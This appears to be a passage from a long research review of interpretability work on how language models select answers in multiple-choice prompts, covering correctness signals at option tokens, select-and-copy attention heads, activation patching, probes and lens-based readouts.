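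The whole-state results look more like the second row. The first column is the most informative because "yellow" is the right answer and in second place in both prompts, so the patch changes only the letter stored with it. B's logit returned to its source level in Llama and three quarters of the way to that level in Qwen. The state at the end of an option apparently contains that option's letter, and the model uses it even when the list shows a different letter. Rich information about content can't explain this, because the patch put the state of "yellow" back after "yellow".

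Feng and Steinhardt found the same in Tulu-13B, though with only two options. The numbers also suggest that the four clusters Sun and colleagues found at the ends of options at least partly reflect letters.

One value fits none of the three rows. When the content has moved, symbol-aligned patching of Llama's whole state should work under every account, but it scores only 0.178. Wong and colleagues suggest that the new state clashes with the text around it, since the state of "yellow" now follows "blue". But the same clash occurs when the symbol has moved, and Llama scores 0.937 there. Because the measure is an average of ratios, a few questions whose source and target logits are nearly equal could distort it, so I would not rely heavily on a single cell as evidence for or against any account.

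Kamath and colleagues provide independent evidence that such a score matters. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. They then broke its hidden states down into *features*, directions that a separately trained network learned to pick out. A "correct answer" feature was active at 1945. The heads that fetch the answer attend to tokens with this feature, and more strongly when the prompt requires a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the feature at 1945 and adding it at another option changed the letter the model gave. The evidence comes from a single prompt, but the intervention changes only the score, as Wong and colleagues' probe patch does, and it works in a much larger commercial model.

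### The winner at the end of the list does not control the answer

The patching results for the four-way winner probe are quite different. Wong and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state that this probe reads, one token at a time. This had almost no effect at the end of the list or at the word "Answer". Faithfulness rose sharply only at the last tokens before the output. At the opening bracket it exceeded 1, meaning that B's logit ended up higher than in the source.

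Patching at the end of the list tests the effect of the winner's place only when the content has moved, because the winner's place is the same in both prompts when only the symbol has moved. The patch failed in both cases. So although the winner's place is available at the end of the list, changing it there doesn't change the answer.

This weakens the claim that models "commit" to a winner before the prompt asks for one. The patch leaves the scores and letters at the four options untouched, so the final token can still attend to them and find the winner again without the end of the list. The winner's position, which the probe finds at the end of the list, may be a by-product or one of several copies. Wong and colleagues write that these signals do not determine the output on their own, but they still propose two stages, in which the model first picks a winner and later converts it into a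 symbol. Their whole-state patches suggest that a shorter route may also be possible, in which a head at the final token attends to the option with the highest score and copies the letter already stored there.

### The true answer or the model's choice

A correctness probe could track the correct option or the one the model will choose. The paper is inconsistent about which it used as the label. It describes the option probe's target as the option the model will select, but elsewhere as the correct option, and in one sentence it equates the two. Its descriptions of the winner probe's target are inconsistent in the same way.

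On easy questions, the true answer and the model's choice are hard to tell apart. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) trained one probe for the true answer and another for the model's choice, both at the final token. On ARC-Challenge, which has harder science questions than ARC-Easy, the true-answer probe picked the same option as the model on 98% of questions, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, the figure was about 62%. A probe trained on ARC-Easy could therefore follow either the true answer or the model's choice and score almost equally well.

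Results on the questions a model gets wrong would show whether the probe tracks the true option or the one the model picks, but Wong and colleagues do not report them separately. In preliminary experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) found that the "correct answer" feature usually stays stronger on the true option even when the model picks another. This suggests that the feature tracks the true option in Claude, but the probe direction in Llama may not track the same thing.

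### When the question comes last

All of Wong and colleagues' prompts put the question before the options. The LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* considers the reverse order. Suppose the prompt lists grey, yellow, blue and pink, then asks for the colour of a ripe banana. At the line break after "yellow", the question hasn't appeared yet, so the model can't record that "yellow" is right. If it answers correctly anyway, it must use another method.

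Even when the question comes first, some options can't be judged correct or incorrect without seeing the others. The post's example is "Which of these hands would win in a game of rock-paper-scissors?", followed by two hands. If the first is paper, it can't be scored correctly at that point, because the answer depends on whether rock or scissors comes next. Ordinary tests contain milder cases, such as a true statement at option A that looks like the answer until option D turns out to be "all of the above".

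A weak signal could form before the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) gave four models the options from three datasets without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer, by up to 33 percentage points. Options written for a test evidently contain hints about which one is right. But such hints can't explain accuracy above 90%, and they don't exist when the same list could go with several questions.

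The post's author looked for combinations of model and task with at least 90% accuracy in both orders, and chose three:

| Model | Task | Question first | Options first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | ARC-Easy | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | find the word that fits a definition | above 90% | above 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | find the option identical to a given word | 100% | 100% |

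For each combination and each order, the author listed the attention heads that together supply 80% of the direct effect on the right letter, the measure that Lieberum and colleagues used for Chinchilla. The two orders gave nearly identical lists: the top heads were the same and ranked the same, and very few heads appeared in only one list. The author argues that if these heads show how the models answer, the models use a similar mechanism in both orders, and that mechanism can't be a correctness signal when the options come first.

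The author acknowledges a gap in the argument. Measuring a head's direct effect reveals little about how the model found the right option, and a list based on direct effect could easily omit a head like Chinchilla's L24 H18, which works mostly through later components. A head on both lists could also attend to the end of "yellow" for different reasons in the two orders, because of a stored score in one and a match with the question in the other. The author also notes that a correctness signal could still assist other mechanisms, and that all the models tested belong to the Llama 3 family.

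Requiring 90% accuracy in both orders also selects combinations in which the model doesn't need a score at the options. In other combinations, the order made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.6% on ARC-Easy with the question first and 55.2% with the options first. On sums of two single-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 80.8% with the question first and 44.4% with the options first. The post calls the difference in accuracy "pretty small", and the options-first order did much better in one case, but drops of 36 points would be expected if these models normally rely on judging each option as they read it.

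### A mark on the item or a search at the end

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, compared the two orders using interventions rather than lists of heads. In their main task, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is given a list such as bus, peach, scooter, phone and pen and has to name the fruit. The options have no labels, so the model answers with the word itself. It gets 99.3% right in either order.

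When the question comes last, a small group of attention heads in the middle layers searches the list for the answer. Their queries at the end of the prompt encode the criterion, such as "is this a fruit?", which the heads match against the meaning of each item. Copying these queries into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle made the model pick the fruit from the new list in 86% of cases. When the question came first, this kind of transfer almost never worked.

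They propose that when the question comes first, the model marks each item as a match or not while reading the list. To test this, they removed any such mark by replacing the hidden states at each item with states from a neutral text that contains the same word but no question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last, so the replacement itself does little damage.

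A further experiment planted the mark on a wrong item. Suppose the list is peach, bus, drum and sofa. The team would take the states at "drum" from a run that asked for a musical instrument. For each other item, they would take the states from a run whose question that item didn't answer, so only "drum" would carry a mark. They also replaced the states at the last two tokens with those from a prompt that asked for a different kind of thing, so "drum" answered neither that prompt's question nor the original one. When the question came before the list, the model chose "drum" as long as the team made this second replacement in the early or middle layers. The planted mark had little influence when the question came last.

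The model seems to use both methods, relying mostly on the marks when it has them. The search queries still form when the question comes first, and copying them from such a prompt into one with the question last made the model follow them in about 40% of cases. These queries probably also explain why the model still answered 46% of the questions correctly without the marks, well above the rate for guessing among about five items.

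This explains the forum post's result without implying that correctness signals are unimportant. A model that is accurate in both orders may still use a different method for each, and the same heads may well deliver the answer whichever method found it. The explanation doesn't fully match the post's case, because the experiments with marks used lists without letters. Sen Sharma and colleagues did test a lettered version with the question last. Disabling 45 of the search heads there cut accuracy from 100% to 0.4%, so the model needs the search at the end in that order. Nobody seems to have tested the post's claim directly by removing the marks from a lettered list in both orders.

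### Passages that come after the options

A search at the end can replace a score at each option better for some comparisons than for others. To find a fruit among the options, the model needs only the meaning of each word, which it can work out before it knows the question. Judging whether an option agrees with a passage is harder to postpone until the end.

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets of reading questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them, nearly the same as with no passage at all. The gap was 6 to 7 points for datasets with short passages and 21 to 25 points for those with long ones. With the passage last, the models could still repeat the options accurately, and adding five solved examples in that order raised accuracy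 by only 3.1 points.

The gap appears to arise because the options can't draw on a passage that comes after them. Encoder models such as BERT, in which every token can draw on every other, showed practically no gap. In the other models, Ok and Lee took the hidden states at the options from a run with the passage first and inserted them into the middle and late layers of a run with the passage last. This recovered 6.0 of the 14.7 points. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2.

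They also ran the opposite test, blocking the options from attending to the passage when it came first. Accuracy fell to 42.5%, lower than with the passage last. Some of that drop is probably due to the disruption itself, since the models were never trained with such a block, so the figure may overstate how much the options' states contribute. The inserted states also contain far more than a score. Inserting them therefore shows that the model benefits from reading an option after the passage, but not that a single correctness direction produces the benefit.

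Both findings can therefore hold for the same model. When the question and any evidence come first, a score at the end of each option can guide the answer, and changing that score changes the letter that Llama, Qwen and Claude choose. When the options come first, the same model can search the list at the end of the prompt, which works very well for simple categories and poorly for long passages. So Wong and colleagues' option probe should fail when the options come before the question, even if the model answers correctly, except to the extent that the options alone give away the answer.

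## Attention heads that pick the right option when the output is wrong

Wong and colleagues trained a probe to read a score from the line break after each option. A model's attention heads also read these line breaks, and a head that matches the end of one option more strongly than the others has in effect picked that option. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2024) compared the picks of single heads with the letters that models output. In several models, one head was right much more often than the model itself. A later revision of the paper added newer models.

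### A choice from one query and several keys

For each option i, a head's *QK-score* is

score(i) = query(final token) · key(line break after option i)

The option with the highest score is the head's choice. Suppose a head has these made-up scores for the banana prompt:

| Option | Score |
|---|---|
| A. grey | 1.2 |
| B. yellow | 3.5 |
| C. blue | 2.9 |
| D. pink | −0.4 |

The head picks B, which is correct even if the model wrongly outputs A. The pick depends only on which option scores highest, so a narrow lead over "blue" gives the same result as a wide one.

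Llama and Qwen models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's location in the text, so how well a query matches a key normally depends on the distance between their tokens as well as on content. The QK-score uses the vectors before this rotation, so the line break with the highest score doesn't always get the largest attention weight. The team also tried the attention weights and got broadly similar results.

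Tulchinskii and colleagues call heads *select-and-copy heads* if they pick out an option in this way and copy information from it to the final token. The QK-score measures only the selection. What the head copies depends on its values, which don't enter the score.

### How often the head beats the output

The team tested 31 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families. They used MMLU, HellaSwag, CosmosQA (questions about a short passage) and HaluDialogue (choosing the next line of a conversation). They added two options to every question, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct. These extra options expose heads unrelated to the task. A head that always picks the last option scores 25% with the original four options, but zero once the two are added. Heads that are good at the task score about the same either way.

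For each model, benchmark and number of solved examples, the team scored every head on 5% of the questions, kept the most accurate one, and tested it on the rest. The results without solved examples include these:

| Model and benchmark | Output | Chosen head |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, MMLU | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% |

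The head is not always better, and MMLU is the hardest benchmark for the method in large models. The team suggests that MMLU depends on general knowledge, while the method is better suited to semantic relations between a question and its options.

They also shuffled the text of the first four options and counted how often the answer was right in both orders. The first version of the paper lists these figures for several Llama models:

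| Model and benchmark | Output right | Output right in both orders | Head right | Head right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HellaSwag | 33.5% | 15.8% | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, CosmosQA | 68.5% | 58.3% | 84.8% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, MMLU | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, MMLU | 59.7% | 48.5% | 56.7% | 39.2% |

In the first row, the head keeps 83% of its right answers after the shuffle, while the output keeps 47%. In the last row, the head keeps 69% and the output 81%. The team selected the best head again after shuffling, so the answers before and after may come from different heads. The figures therefore show how stable the method is more than how stable any one head is.

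### Trouble with the format

The 25-point gap on HellaSwag probably overstates the model's hidden knowledge because it is measured against a weak baseline, an output accuracy of 39%. Adding one solved example to the prompt closes most of the gap. So does the correction proposed in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, which estimates how much a model favours each letter regardless of the options and removes that preference from its scores.

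Llama 2 7B shows the same thing on MMLU, though less so on HellaSwag:

| Solved examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, output | 26.7% | 39.1% | 43.1% | 43.8% |
| MMLU, head | 33.6% | 40.7% | 42.1% | 42.7% |
| HellaSwag, output | 26.5% | 28.8% | 30.6% | 34.6% |
| HellaSwag, head | 33.0% | 37.1% | 40.4% | 42.3% |

Without examples, this model's output on MMLU was right on 73% of the questions whose answer was A and on 0.6% of those whose answer was C. With five examples, its accuracy was between 38% and 53% for each letter. So most of the head's gain in accuracy on MMLU seems to come from avoiding letter bias, which a couple of examples also reduce.

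The results are more mixed after fine-tuning. When the team trained Llama 2 7B on each of the four benchmarks and tested it without examples in the prompt, the output was slightly more accurate than the head on three of them. On HaluDialogue, the output scored 92.3% and the head 90.5%. Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered the output's score to 47.4% but the head's only to 85.8%. The example apparently disrupted the output far more than the head's selection of an option.

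The largest gaps between the accuracy of the best head and that of the output appear in models trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Think, Align, Select*, Obozov, Tulchinskii and colleagues tested models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. When Qwen3-14B had to output a letter immediately, it was right on 15.4% of the questions, while its best head was right on 45.0%. When the prompt told the model to think step by step first, the output was right on 44.0% and the head on 42.3%. A larger gap remained after reasoning in a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, where the output was right on 35.2% and the head on 49.7%.

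The model was trained to reason before answering, so its score of 15% when it must output a letter immediately is probably a poor measure of the information it holds. The head's higher score therefore may not show that the head already holds what the model otherwise needs up to 3,000 tokens of reasoning to find. The gaps were also much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where no head beat the immediate output by more than eight points.

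*Listening to the Wise Few* also compares the heads with the older method of scoring each answer's text as a continuation. On MMLU without examples, the text score picked the right answer 38% of the time and the head 35%. On HellaSwag, the figures were 52% and 38%. The heads therefore don't recover everything the model can use to tell good answers from bad ones. A HellaSwag continuation is right largely because it reads naturally, and the probability of the text measures this more directly than the heads do.

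### One head out of a thousand

Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so the best one will look good partly by luck. If every head guessed among six options, each would be right about 17% of the time, but the luckiest would score around 22% on the 500 questions used for selection. That head would fall back to about 17% on new questions. The team reports accuracy on the other 95% of the questions, so this kind of luck can't explain the gains.

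The selection still uses the right answers to 500 questions, which the plain output doesn't. This makes the QK-score partly a trained readout, like a probe with a thousand possible settings. To see how much depends on those answers, Tulchinskii and colleagues ranked the heads without them:

rank score = average attention to the line breaks × share of questions on which the head does not pick its favourite option

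A head that ignores the options gets a low score, and so does one that nearly always picks the same option. In Llama 2 7B, the four heads with the most consistent accuracy all ranked in the top 20 by this score. In Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the top-ranked head was also accurate across all four benchmarks. Attention alone is therefore enough to identify heads that select options, and many of the same heads rank highest on different benchmarks, which is fairly strong evidence that they are not just an artifact of the selection.

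They are far from neutral judges, though. The first version of the paper reports how often two of the best heads in Llama 2 7B were right on MMLU for each correct letter, without solved examples:

| Correct letter | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 73.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 28.3% |
| Layer 14, head 20 | 43.9% | 9.0% | 10.8% | 60.2% |
| Layer 14, head 24 | 30.7% | 58.5% | 33.2% | 14.4% |

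One head favours options at the ends of the list, and the other favours those in the middle. One question asks which singer appeared in the baseball film *A League of Their Own*, and the named options are Brandy, Madonna, Garth Brooks and Whitney Houston. Head 24 picks Madonna, the correct answer, and head 20 picks Whitney Houston. Adding five examples to the prompt made the model's output fairly even across the options, but the heads stayed biased. Head 20 was then right on 78% of the questions with the answer A and 12% of those with the answer D. This may be why the output catches up with the QK-score on MMLU, since the output can draw on many heads whose biases partly cancel out, while the QK-score relies on one.

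### What the match says about the answer's text

In the revised paper, all 28 heads in the first layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B choose A, whatever the right answer. The team calls this a positional prior, but tied scores probably explain it. The same line-break token follows every option, and in a model that encodes position only by rotation, that token has the same hidden state everywhere before the first attention layer. Every option therefore gets the same QK-score, and code that picks the highest score often returns the first option when scores are tied.

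Any difference between the keys in later layers must come from what attention has brought to the line breaks. For a head to pick "yellow" over "grey", "blue" and "pink", the model must have used something about what these words mean. But a high score at "yellow" can come about in several ways:

| Content of the query at the final token | Content of the key after "yellow" |
|---|---|
| the colour yellow, or "colour of a ripe banana" | the meaning of the option |
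| much the same in every prompt | a correctness signal |
| "second" | the option's place in the list |

In the first case, the final token holds something close to the answer string, or at least a description that fits it. In the second, the model has already evaluated each option at its line break, and the query only needs to match a high value. In the third, another component has already identified the best option, and this head only retrieves that result. The accuracy of the QK-score is compatible with all three. Replacing the query with its average over many prompts would help distinguish them, because the head should still pick the right option in the second case but fail in the other two.

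The score shows only that the second line break matches best, and the experimenter has to look at the prompt to find that this option is "yellow". If the options were grey, purple, blue and pink, with no yellow, one of the four would still have the highest score. It is unknown whether a head would then choose "None of the above", because that option was never correct in these experiments.

The synthetic task comes closest to a test of string matching. Each question is which option "corresponds to" a given word, such as "optimal", and only one option repeats that word, much like the "concent" test that Lieberum and colleagues gave to Chinchilla. In Llama 2 7B, the best head picked the right option on 99.5% of the English questions. Two heads that did well on the real benchmarks also kept working with up to 24 options, while the accuracy of the model's output fell below chance.

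The team then generated the task in Italian, French and Russian. The best head reached 100% in each, and seven of the ten best heads were the same in all four languages. Llama 3.1 8B had at least 30 heads that scored 97.5% or more in every language. The heads are therefore not tied to English, but they may not match meanings across languages, since the word in the question and the right option are identical. A head could match the word itself, or detect a signal at the option that its word had already appeared. Asking for the French word that corresponds to an English one would be a better test of meaning.

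When symbols or a random mix of letters replaced the labels A to D, the four best heads in Llama 2 7B became less accurate on the synthetic task, although another head, in layer 12, stayed accurate throughout. The best heads in Llama 3 8B were much more stable. New labels should have made no difference if the queries and keys held only the meaning of the words, so those in Llama 2 7B evidently also contain something about the label or the format. This agrees with Wong and colleagues' patching results, in which the state at the end of an option carried that option's letter.

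### From the head's choice to the output

To test whether the heads that pick the right option also influence the output, Tulchinskii and colleagues set the outputs of the ten best heads to zero in Llama base models. As a control, they removed ten random heads from the same middle layers. Without the best heads, accuracy fell close to chance on most benchmarks, and sometimes below it. The models' output therefore depends on these heads, even though it is often less accurate than their choices.

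The comparison with random heads matters because setting a head's output to zero gives the later layers an abnormal input, which may itself cause some of the damage. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, removing the selected heads also did substantial damage, but removing random heads sometimes did about as much. The team suspects that other heads take part in the decision when a model has had further training. The ablation is therefore better evidence for the base models than for the instruction-tuned ones.

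For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the revised paper also compares the output and the chosen head question by question:

| Benchmark | Both right | Only the head right | Only the output right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.1% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 24.9% |
| CosmosQA | 79.3% | 8.6% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| HellaSwag | 76.7% | 5.9% | 5.3% | 12.1% |
| HaluDialogue | 48.1% | 15.1% | 6.4% | 30.4% |

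Tulchinskii and colleagues treat the third column as a direct test of whether the right answer gets lost before the final decision. On MMLU, the head was right on 24% of the questions that the output got wrong, but a blind guess among the four real options would be right on 25% of them. The net gain is more informative, because any two imperfect methods will each be right on some questions that the other gets wrong. The net gain is 1.9 points on MMLU, 0.7 on HellaSwag (where the difference could be chance), 6.0 on CosmosQA and 8.6 on HaluDialogue. For this model, right choices that don't reach the output seem to be a real but modest source of error, and the size of the effect depends a lot on the benchmark.

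Just before the middle of the same model, up to 25 of the 28 heads in a layer pick the last option, F, which is never correct, whether or not the model goes on to answer correctly. About two thirds of the way through, the right option takes the lead on questions that the model gets right, and it reaches 22 of the 28 heads some layers later. On questions that the model gets wrong, no option gets more than about half of the heads from that point on. The revised paper calls this "a failure to consolidate". On this account, the chosen head is often one of a minority that has the right option, and there may never have been a settled right answer for later layers to overturn. The first version of the paper had suggested instead that models handle the question better in their middle layers and then tend to revise the answer in later ones.

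### Line breaks and labels

Lieberum and colleagues found that Chinchilla's correct letter heads attend to the labels, while the QK-score works best at the end of each option. Tulchinskii and colleagues describe the Chinchilla heads as a special case of select-and-copy heads, but the two findings seem to concern different steps. A correct letter head needs a final token that already contains the right position or letter, whereas a head that attends to the line breaks after the options can make the selection itself. The closest match to this second kind of head in Chinchilla is the content gatherer L24 H18.

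In Llama 2 7B, scores computed at the labels were almost useless without solved examples, while scores computed at the line breaks were already more accurate than the model's output. With five examples, some heads did better at the labels, but these were not the heads that worked at the line breaks. The model thus seems able to select an option, such as "yellow", before it can reliably turn that choice into its letter, B. This would explain how a head can be right while the output is wrong.

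The layers are also consistent with separate heads handling the two steps. The best heads of Qwen 2.5 1.5B lie in layers 16 to 22 of 28, and in a fine-tuned version of the same model, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the bias towards A fades only from about layer 22. But not every model needs separate heads, because a select-and-copy head could also copy a letter stored at the line break. The Llama 3 heads listed in the forum post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* include both kinds, so those models may use both routes.

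The label step can also affect accuracy on its own. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, gave models questions about images and changed only the labels. In Qwen2.5-VL, they picked out heads that attend strongly to the labels and measured the most attended label's lead over the second. On V*Bench, a test of fine visual detail, lowercase letters gave an average lead of 0.65 and accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 0.50 and 74.3% for Roman numerals. Across five sets of labels, the correlation between lead and accuracy was 0.93, and it was equally high across four sets on a second benchmark. Five label sets are a small sample, and a correlation can't show that weaker attention causes the errors. But because only the labels changed, the lost accuracy must come from how the model handles them.

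## What a readout of hidden states returns when the output is a letter

The QK-score points to an option's line break, and the experimenter then has to look up that this option says "yellow". Getting the answer itself takes a *readout*, a method that turns a hidden state into something a person can interpret. Its format limits what it can return. Vocabulary projection gives single tokens, a probe gives one of a few classes fixed in training, and newer methods give sentences. For the banana prompt, the possibilities are roughly these:

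| Readout | Line break after "yellow" | Line break after the last option | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary projection | words related to "yellow", then C | perhaps a colour, then "Answer" | perhaps a colour, then B |
| Trained probe | a score for this option, its letter or its place | the winner's place | the winner's place or letter, or a colour if the probe has colours as classes |
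| Text-producing method | a description of the option, perhaps a verdict on it | a description of the list, perhaps the winner | a sentence naming B, "yellow" or both |

The C in the first row is misleading because the label C is the next token in the prompt after the line that ends in "yellow". A late layer will therefore favour C there whether or not "yellow" is right.

### Vocabulary projection and the tuned lens

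*The Hard Decision Layer* ranks the labels A to D by their projected logits at the final token and finds the layer at which the model's eventual answer rises most. It covers four models and four datasets, with 100 questions from each dataset. These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA:

| Model | Layer of the jump | Before it | From it onwards | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
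| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The paper concludes that the models commit to an answer at this layer. But the method scores only the labels, so the figures would be the same if Qwen had selected "yellow" at layer 15. The paper acknowledges that earlier layers may favour other forms of the same choice, such as "b" or "second".

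Its test with roman numerals supports the same conclusion. On QASC, a set of science questions, Qwen's accuracy from layer 25 onwards averaged 70% with letters and 57% with roman numerals, but at the last layer it was 72% with letters and 77% with roman numerals. Qwen could evidently identify the answers just as well with roman numerals, but favoured the right label later in the network.

The tuned lens inserts its learned translation before the usual projection:

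logits = W_U · LN(A(ℓ) · h + b(ℓ))

Each layer ℓ has its own matrix A and vector b. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026), which compares several lenses on the same hidden states, fits these matrices and vectors on 200 passages of plain text. The training target is still the model's own prediction, which here is a letter.

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, has a different target. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces it as a way to find words that a model is ready to say now or later. Its matrix J replaces the learned translation:

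logits = W_U · LN(J(ℓ) · h)

J(ℓ) is the average effect of a small change in the hidden state h at layer ℓ on the last layer, at the same token and all later ones, over a thousand prompts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, the lens showed the predicted next token instead.

"Yellow" could therefore rank high in the middle layers even though the model is about to output B. "Grey", "blue" and "pink" could too, because the model has also just read them and might mention them. Finding "yellow" among the top ten tokens tells us little unless we also know where the other three rank.

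The result also depends on which token is read. In *The Elephant in the Question*, the logit lens and the J-lens recovered an object's name for most of the questions put to one model, but only at the best later token, usually a chat-format token. Searching many tokens raises the odds of finding a name by chance, so the same search should be run on the wrong options for comparison.

Results from a similar task give some reason to expect that a readout would include the answer's text. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tests DeepSeek V3 on questions about the position of letters in a name that the model first has to work out, such as a country's capital, with filler tokens before the answer. The readout's ten highest-ranked tokens included the name in 63% of cases with ten dots as filler, and in about 90% in one condition with counting as filler. The name was never the top token. Wiegreffe and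 colleagues plot the highest score of any token other than the labels, so their plots could miss "yellow" even if they identified that token.

Barez and colleagues note that the J-lens, like the other lenses, can only show single tokens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) give the example of a state that represents "black hole" while the lens shows only "black", which would fit "black coffee" equally well. Their method generates candidate phrases from such first tokens, runs the model on each candidate in a fixed prompt to derive a vector for the whole phrase, and compares that vector with the original state.

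Across five models, the right phrase reached the top ten in 36.6% of cases with the J-lens and in 54.5% with a related lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right phrase to the candidates, the figure rose to between 80.2% and 98.8%, depending on the model and lens, so most failures occurred because the phrase was not among the candidates. A multiple-choice question avoids this problem because it supplies the candidates. It is harder in another way, because the prompt spells out all four options and may leave traces of each, while Gong and colleagues' prompts only hinted at the phrase.

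### What probes can return

The probes that Park and colleagues trained at the final token have one class per option. They can return "option 2" but never "yellow". Still, they often beat the model's own output. Park and colleagues also adjusted the hidden states so that the part that predicts the model's choice agreed with the part that predicts the right answer:

| Dataset and model | Output | Probe for the right answer | Output after adjusting six layers |
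|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 76.3% | 73.5% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| BBQ-Age, Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |

The adjustment shows that these directions affect the output, but the large gain on BBQ, a test of social bias, can be explained without hidden knowledge. The correct answer to about half of BBQ's questions is that the text does not give enough information to decide. Llama chose that option in only 13 to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38 to 51%. A probe trained on the answer key can learn that this kind of option is often right, and then it only has to find where the option appears in the list.

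The directions do not seem tied to particular labels. Directions from TruthfulQA, where the options are labelled 1 to 4, raised the agreement between output and probe by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, where they are labelled A to C. This is consistent with a code for list position, and perhaps for something more abstract. Park and colleagues also applied the adjustment to open questions. Qwen's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. The gain on TruthfulQA is small, but a larger one might suggest that the directions encode more than list position, because these prompts contain no list of options.

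*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) removes letters and positions from the input. A frozen language model processes the question and each option in separate runs, so no hidden state can encode an option's letter or its position in a list. Two small trained networks map the resulting vectors into a shared space, and the method picks the option closest to the question.

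With Qwen3-8B, this reached 46.0% on medical exam questions, where guessing gets 25%. Pairing the questions with other questions' options reduced accuracy to chance, so the readout uses the content of both the question and the options. But it measures what two separate texts have in common, which doesn't show what a model holds after reading four options together. Accuracy was much lower on questions containing words such as "except" or "not" (34.9%, against 48.7% for the rest), as expected if closeness partly measures whether an option belongs to the question's topic.

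A probe at the final token can also detect the word the model is about to write rather than the answer it has settled on. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) separated the two in written reasoning. Qwen3.5-4B solved puzzles with several named candidates, and the researchers probed the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong one. A probe for the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the eventual answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected from guessing. A probe for the answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model stated its conclusion and right 85.7% of the time one token before.

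The pattern didn't hold when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, where a different kind of probe decoded the final answer much better than the next mention. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and probe together, so they can't tell which changes caused the difference.

Suppose a lettered prompt lists "yellow" as option B and the model is about to write B at the final token. We would expect to be able to decode B there from any model that can answer, and doing so does not show when the model decided. Decoding "yellow" there would be more informative because that word is not the next output.

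### A probe that learned "second" or "B"

Suppose a researcher trains a four-class probe on the final token's hidden state. Every training prompt labels its options A to D in order, and the right option is equally often first, second, third and fourth. On new prompts of the same kind, the probe scores 96%, and the researcher announces that it reads the model's answer. Then the labels change. The model keeps answering correctly, and the probe's prediction depends on what it learned:

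| Options | Model's output | Probe that learned the symbol | Probe that learned the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. grey, B. yellow, C. blue, D. pink | B | B | B |
| A. grey, B. blue, C. yellow, D. pink | C | C | C |
| D. grey, C. yellow, B. blue, A. pink | C | C | B |
| C. pink, D. blue, A. grey, B. yellow | B | B | D |
| Q. grey, Z. yellow, R. blue, X. pink | Z | no suitable class | B |

The second row resembles an ordinary robustness test, and both probes pass it. In the third row, the position probe predicts "B", which here means the second option. A researcher who looks up B in the prompt will report that the model chose "blue", when it chose "yellow".

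Reversing the letters gives a clearer result than shuffling them at random. When the options are labeled D, C, B and A, no letter keeps its usual place, so the position probe's accuracy against the output letter drops to nearly 0%. After a random shuffle it stays at about 25%, so a researcher could mistake a systematic error for noise.

A clean result for one code still doesn't show that the other is missing. The state may hold both, and the probe may add them up:

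score of a class = a × (evidence from position) + b × (evidence from symbol)

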